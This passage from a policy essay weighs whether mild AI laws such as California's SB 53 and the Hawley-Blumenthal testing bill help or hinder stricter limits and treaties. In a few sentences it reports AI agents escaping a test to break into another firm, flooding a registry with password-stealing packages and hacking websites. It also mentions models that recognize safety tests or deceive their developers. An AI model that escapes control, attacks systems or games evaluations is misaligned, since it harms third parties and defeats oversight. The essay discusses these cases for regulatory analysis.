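Salib was answering people who wanted clearer or federal rules. Someone who wants stricter rules also has to consider how a mild law affects the chance of a strict one. Suppose a strict law has a 20 percent chance of passing if legislators do nothing now, and a 10 percent chance if they pass a mild law first. The mild law is worth supporting only if it does at least a ninth as much good as the strict one. People who think only a halt can prevent extinction may doubt that it does that much good. If the mild law instead makes a strict one more likely, it is worth supporting even if it does little by itself.

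### When a weak law blocks a stronger one

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argued that weak regulation can do as much harm as none. In their account, companies facing demands for a ban endorse milder rules, which then look like a reasonable middle ground and, once they become law, make the companies' existing practices seem legitimate. Brennan and her colleagues worried most about a federal law that required some disclosure and stopped states from requiring more.

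Brennan and colleagues give the example of facial recognition. In 2019 many campaigners wanted to ban police from using it. Washington State instead passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that Brennan and colleagues describe as prescribing optional audits and consultation. The campaign continued, and in 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using the technology. A weak law is much less of an obstacle to stronger limits if other governments remain free to pass them.

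US cigarette regulation shows how weak domestic laws can hinder stronger limits. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packs and barred regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. As that date approached, federal regulators prepared tougher rules, and Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. The 1965 law had delayed stronger rules by a few years. But the law that banned broadcast advertising also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds, a restriction Congress did not relax until 2009.

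Weak state laws can also give companies a reason to seek preemption, although they did not start the push for it. House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, when no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Later federal proposals have paired preemption with more federal regulation. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described Senate talks in September on letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. The package would also have stopped states from enforcing their laws on some AI risks.

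Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would avoid much of this danger by leaving stricter state laws in force, but someone would still have to decide which laws count as stricter. If a state law required faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal act, for example, a company could ask a court to strike down the whole state law.

### What light rules can build

Light rules can prepare for strict ones in several ways, and some are more useful for this than others.

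| Measure | What it could contribute to a later limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Slow foreign rivals, which eases the pressure to race | May encourage other countries to make their own chips |
| A public standards body | An overseer, and an agreed account of good practice | Its standards may arrive late |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | A measurement that could trigger a ban on release | Models may recognize the tests, and companies can train for them |
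| Published safety frameworks | Let outsiders compare companies' promises | A company can publish a lax framework |
| Notice of large training runs | Tells inspectors where to look | Does little until a limit exists |
| Whistleblower protection | Brings hidden risks to light | Depends on somebody coming forward |
| Incident reports | Show legislators what has gone wrong | May arrive only after serious harm |
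| Security against model theft | Stops rivals from catching up by copying | Effective security is too costly to count as a light rule |

The case for starting early, as *Radical Optionality* argues, is that governments may run out of time to prepare if they wait until the future of AI is clear. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in a proposed federal framework, including audits and tests for severe risks, relied on methods that nobody had yet developed. If a legislature passed a strict law tomorrow, regulators might therefore have no reliable way to apply it.

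Light rules also reach companies that would not act voluntarily. Lawfare noted that SB 53 compels transparency from developers that have not followed the best safety practices, and gave Elon Musk's xAI as an example.

The usefulness of an incident-reporting law depends heavily on its drafting. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the kind of incident such a law should bring to light. But three of SB 53's four categories of reportable incident require physical harm, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A company may therefore have no duty to tell California that its model escaped a test and attacked another firm. OpenAI did report the breach to the European Commission's AI Office, though the EU's definition of a reportable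 incident is also uncertain. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some designed to steal passwords.

A law that misses such events could lead legislators to mistake a short list of reports for a sign of safety. So far, the gap in SB 53 has instead led California's governor to order officials to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers loss of control. LawAI has proposed requiring reports of autonomous cyberattacks whether or not they cause harm, and letting the state add new categories without another statute. The breach created the demand for change, but SB 53 gave officials an existing reporting system to improve.

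### Does one law lead to a stronger one?

The bargaining models give some reason to think that weak laws hinder stronger limits, because a mild law makes the status quo more acceptable to the pivotal voter. Suppose strictness is measured on a scale where 0 is no law, and the pivotal voter prefers 3. That voter will accept a limit as strict as 6 if there is no law, but only up to 4 if there is already a law at 2.

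That changes if the mild law alters what the voter wants. If two years of incident reports move the voter's ideal from 3 to 4, the limit returns to 6. In general, a law of strictness *q* must raise the voter's ideal by more than *q*/2 to make a stricter successor possible than if there had been no law. A very mild law therefore doesn't need to change opinions much, but it may produce too little information to change them.

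The state laws suggest that a first law makes later ones more like it, whether they would otherwise have been weaker or stronger. SB 53 gave New York and Illinois a minimum to build on, but it also led New York to drop its ban on dangerous releases. MultiState (2025) called SB 53 a small step that later laws could build on, and foresaw that New York might amend its bill to match.

A state can also weaken its existing laws. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the earlier act, so an ambitious law may be harder to keep than a modest one.

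Modest bills can fail too. Utah's HB 286 would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, much like SB 53. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House objected to the whole bill, telling the state Senate's majority leader that it was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)).

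Research outside AI is also divided. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein ran six experiments and found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a "nudge" that enrolled households in green energy by default. The researchers thought the nudge gave false hope of a cheap solution. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve. Sponsors usually present their laws as historic, but supporters of a mild AI law could instead be frank about its limits.

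*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle et al., 2018) describes the opposite process in Germany and California. Early climate policies removed obstacles to stricter ones by making clean technology cheaper, creating companies that benefited from further rules and building up the agencies to run them. Illinois's AI safety law has begun to create a similar interest in further rules by giving auditors a market. But a limit on AI training has no obvious equivalent of cheap solar panels, which can replace coal as a source of electricity.

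Psychologists have also tested whether people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a large one. Beaman and colleagues reviewed this work in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found that the effect was weak and sometimes reversed. The experiments involved individuals, so they are poor evidence about legislatures.

A recent fight over data centers is a closer test of refusing a weak bill. In September 2026 Senate Republicans proposed requiring utility regulators to consider charging data centers for the grid upgrades they need. The House had passed the measure 417 to 3, but Senate Democrats called it optional and blocked it (Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026)). In November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a different bill meant to make data centers pay for the energy they use, according to HeadTopics' *Senate passes bipartisan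 permitting bill to speed energy projects*. Refusing the first bill seems to have done the Democrats little harm. But they won an election between the two votes, and the second bill also gave energy companies faster permits, which many environmental groups opposed. The House has yet to vote on the second bill.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a federal bill, is explicitly designed as a first step. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A company that released a model without complying would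 owe at least $1 million a day, the most New York can charge for an entire first violation.

The bill requires a company to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but the model doesn't have to pass them. A company could therefore receive a government report describing serious dangers and release the model anyway. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, covering possible licenses and monitoring of AI hardware, and then update it every year until the program expired after seven years. The program would also have to develop options for nationalization in case superintelligence seemed likely.

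David Abecassis, a lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, supported the bill in MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). He acknowledged that it would not by itself prevent superintelligence, but argued that it would show mandatory evaluation can work, give the government people who understand the technology, and set a precedent for imposing costs on AI development. He also expected it to make the United States more credible in negotiations, since other governments could see that it could regulate its own companies.

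He found two main gaps. The bill doesn't require developers to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally, although an uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous before anyone released it. The department's plan also wouldn't have to explain how the United States could be sure that other countries were restraining their own developers.

The threshold is another weakness. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, but Congress would have to approve it by law. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, which would let them avoid the program.

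The program might also do little without money. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) pointed out that the bill provides no new funding, and called it a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to grow into active regulation. Abecassis hopes it will, but the prospect could also unite opponents who would otherwise tolerate a few tests.

The bill was still waiting for a vote when its sponsors wrote to congressional leaders in September 2026, citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the elections, and Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The testing program might instead pass as part of a larger bill. A draft bill from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office includes a title whose section headings match those of the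 Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

### What a treaty would need at home

To carry out an AI treaty, a country would need capable agencies as well as an implementing statute. A country that already kept a register of chips and data centers might meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for registering large clusters, while one that first had to pass a law and hire staff would probably miss it.

Reporting duties would help sooner, because the incident channel between Washington and Beijing depends on them. State laws partly meet this need, since California's officials may share the reports they receive with the federal government. LawAI notes that European regulators can also share some of what they learn with American regulators. If the federal government received reports directly, it would depend less on other regulators to share information.

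A domestic law can also make a treaty less likely. In the earlier example, the home country's pivotal voter wanted a limit of 4 if the treaty also bound the rival, and would accept up to 8 rather than have no law. With a domestic law already set at 2, that voter would accept only up to 6. To offset this drop, the law would have to make the voter more worried about AI or more confident in inspections.

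Greg Casar, who sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence with Bernie Sanders, thinks domestic limits would help the negotiations. He said they would show China that the United States was serious, and that an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, because they train their models on American ones (MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*). Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, rejected the idea that China would follow if the United States limited itself. American restraint could also weaken the negotiators' position, since China would have less reason to make concessions in return for limits the United States had already adopted.

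### A statute that waits for rivals

A conditional statute might satisfy both Casar and Guthrie. Congress would pass a strict limit now, but it would take effect only when China accepted an equal one. Sanders and Casar's ban, by contrast, would apply whatever China did.

Some laws already depend on what another government does. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. Congress has passed laws that depend on the actions of foreign governments since the early nineteenth century, and the Supreme Court upheld one in 1813.

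Suppose again that the home country's pivotal voter will accept a limit of 4 when acting alone and up to 8 if the rival is bound too. Congress could pass a law that simply sets the limit at 4. It could add a fixed trigger that tightens the limit to 8 once the rival accepts a limit of 8. Or it could add a matching clause that tightens the home limit in step with the rival's, up to 8.

| Strictest limit the rival accepts | Plain law | Law with a fixed trigger | Law with a matching clause |
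|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The matching clause does at least as well in every row, but it has to be in the first law. Once a plain law at 4 is in force, a voter who wants a 4 when the rival is bound will block any increase, even if the rival offers to accept a stricter limit. Congress avoids that second vote by voting on both stages at once.

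The wording of the trigger could still keep the law from taking effect. If the American limit starts only when China's is in force, and China's starts only when the American one is in force, neither will start. Each law should instead require only that the other country has adopted an equivalent text, and both should take effect on the same date a few months later.

Somebody also has to certify that the condition has been met. Presidents usually make such findings about foreign governments, and a president who opposes the limit could refuse. Trump, who has rejected international regulation of AI, might well refuse. Congress could give the decision to an independent commission, but a president might challenge that in court as an intrusion on foreign policy.

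A government that promises stricter limits if other countries act can more easily refuse to adopt them when the condition is vague. In 2009 the European Union set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and offered 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts. It never decided that they had done enough, so the target stayed at 20 percent. Compute thresholds are easier to compare across countries than climate policies, but officials could still argue about whether China was enforcing its limit.

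A president may also certify too readily. In 1810 Congress reopened trade with Britain and France, which had both been seizing American ships. Under the law, if either country stopped, the United States would cut off trade with the other unless it stopped too. Napoleon's government announced that it was revoking the decrees that authorized the seizures. President Madison accepted the announcement and restored the restrictions on Britain, but France kept seizing American ships. An AI law that relied on a Chinese announcement could fail in the same way, and an American statute cannot give inspectors the right to enter Chinese data centers. The two governments would need to agree on inspections before the trigger could be trusted, so a conditional law would shorten treaty negotiations but not replace them.

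The law would also need to specify what happens if China later cheats. If the American limit lapsed automatically, a false alarm could end both countries' restraint within days. A waiting period would give inspectors time to check, but would also give a cheating government a longer head start.

Opponents of any limit might support a conditional statute because they could make it less likely to take effect. They could add India, Russia and every country with a large data center to the list of rivals that must accept the limit first. Meanwhile, companies could keep training larger models, and Congress could repeal the law before it applied.
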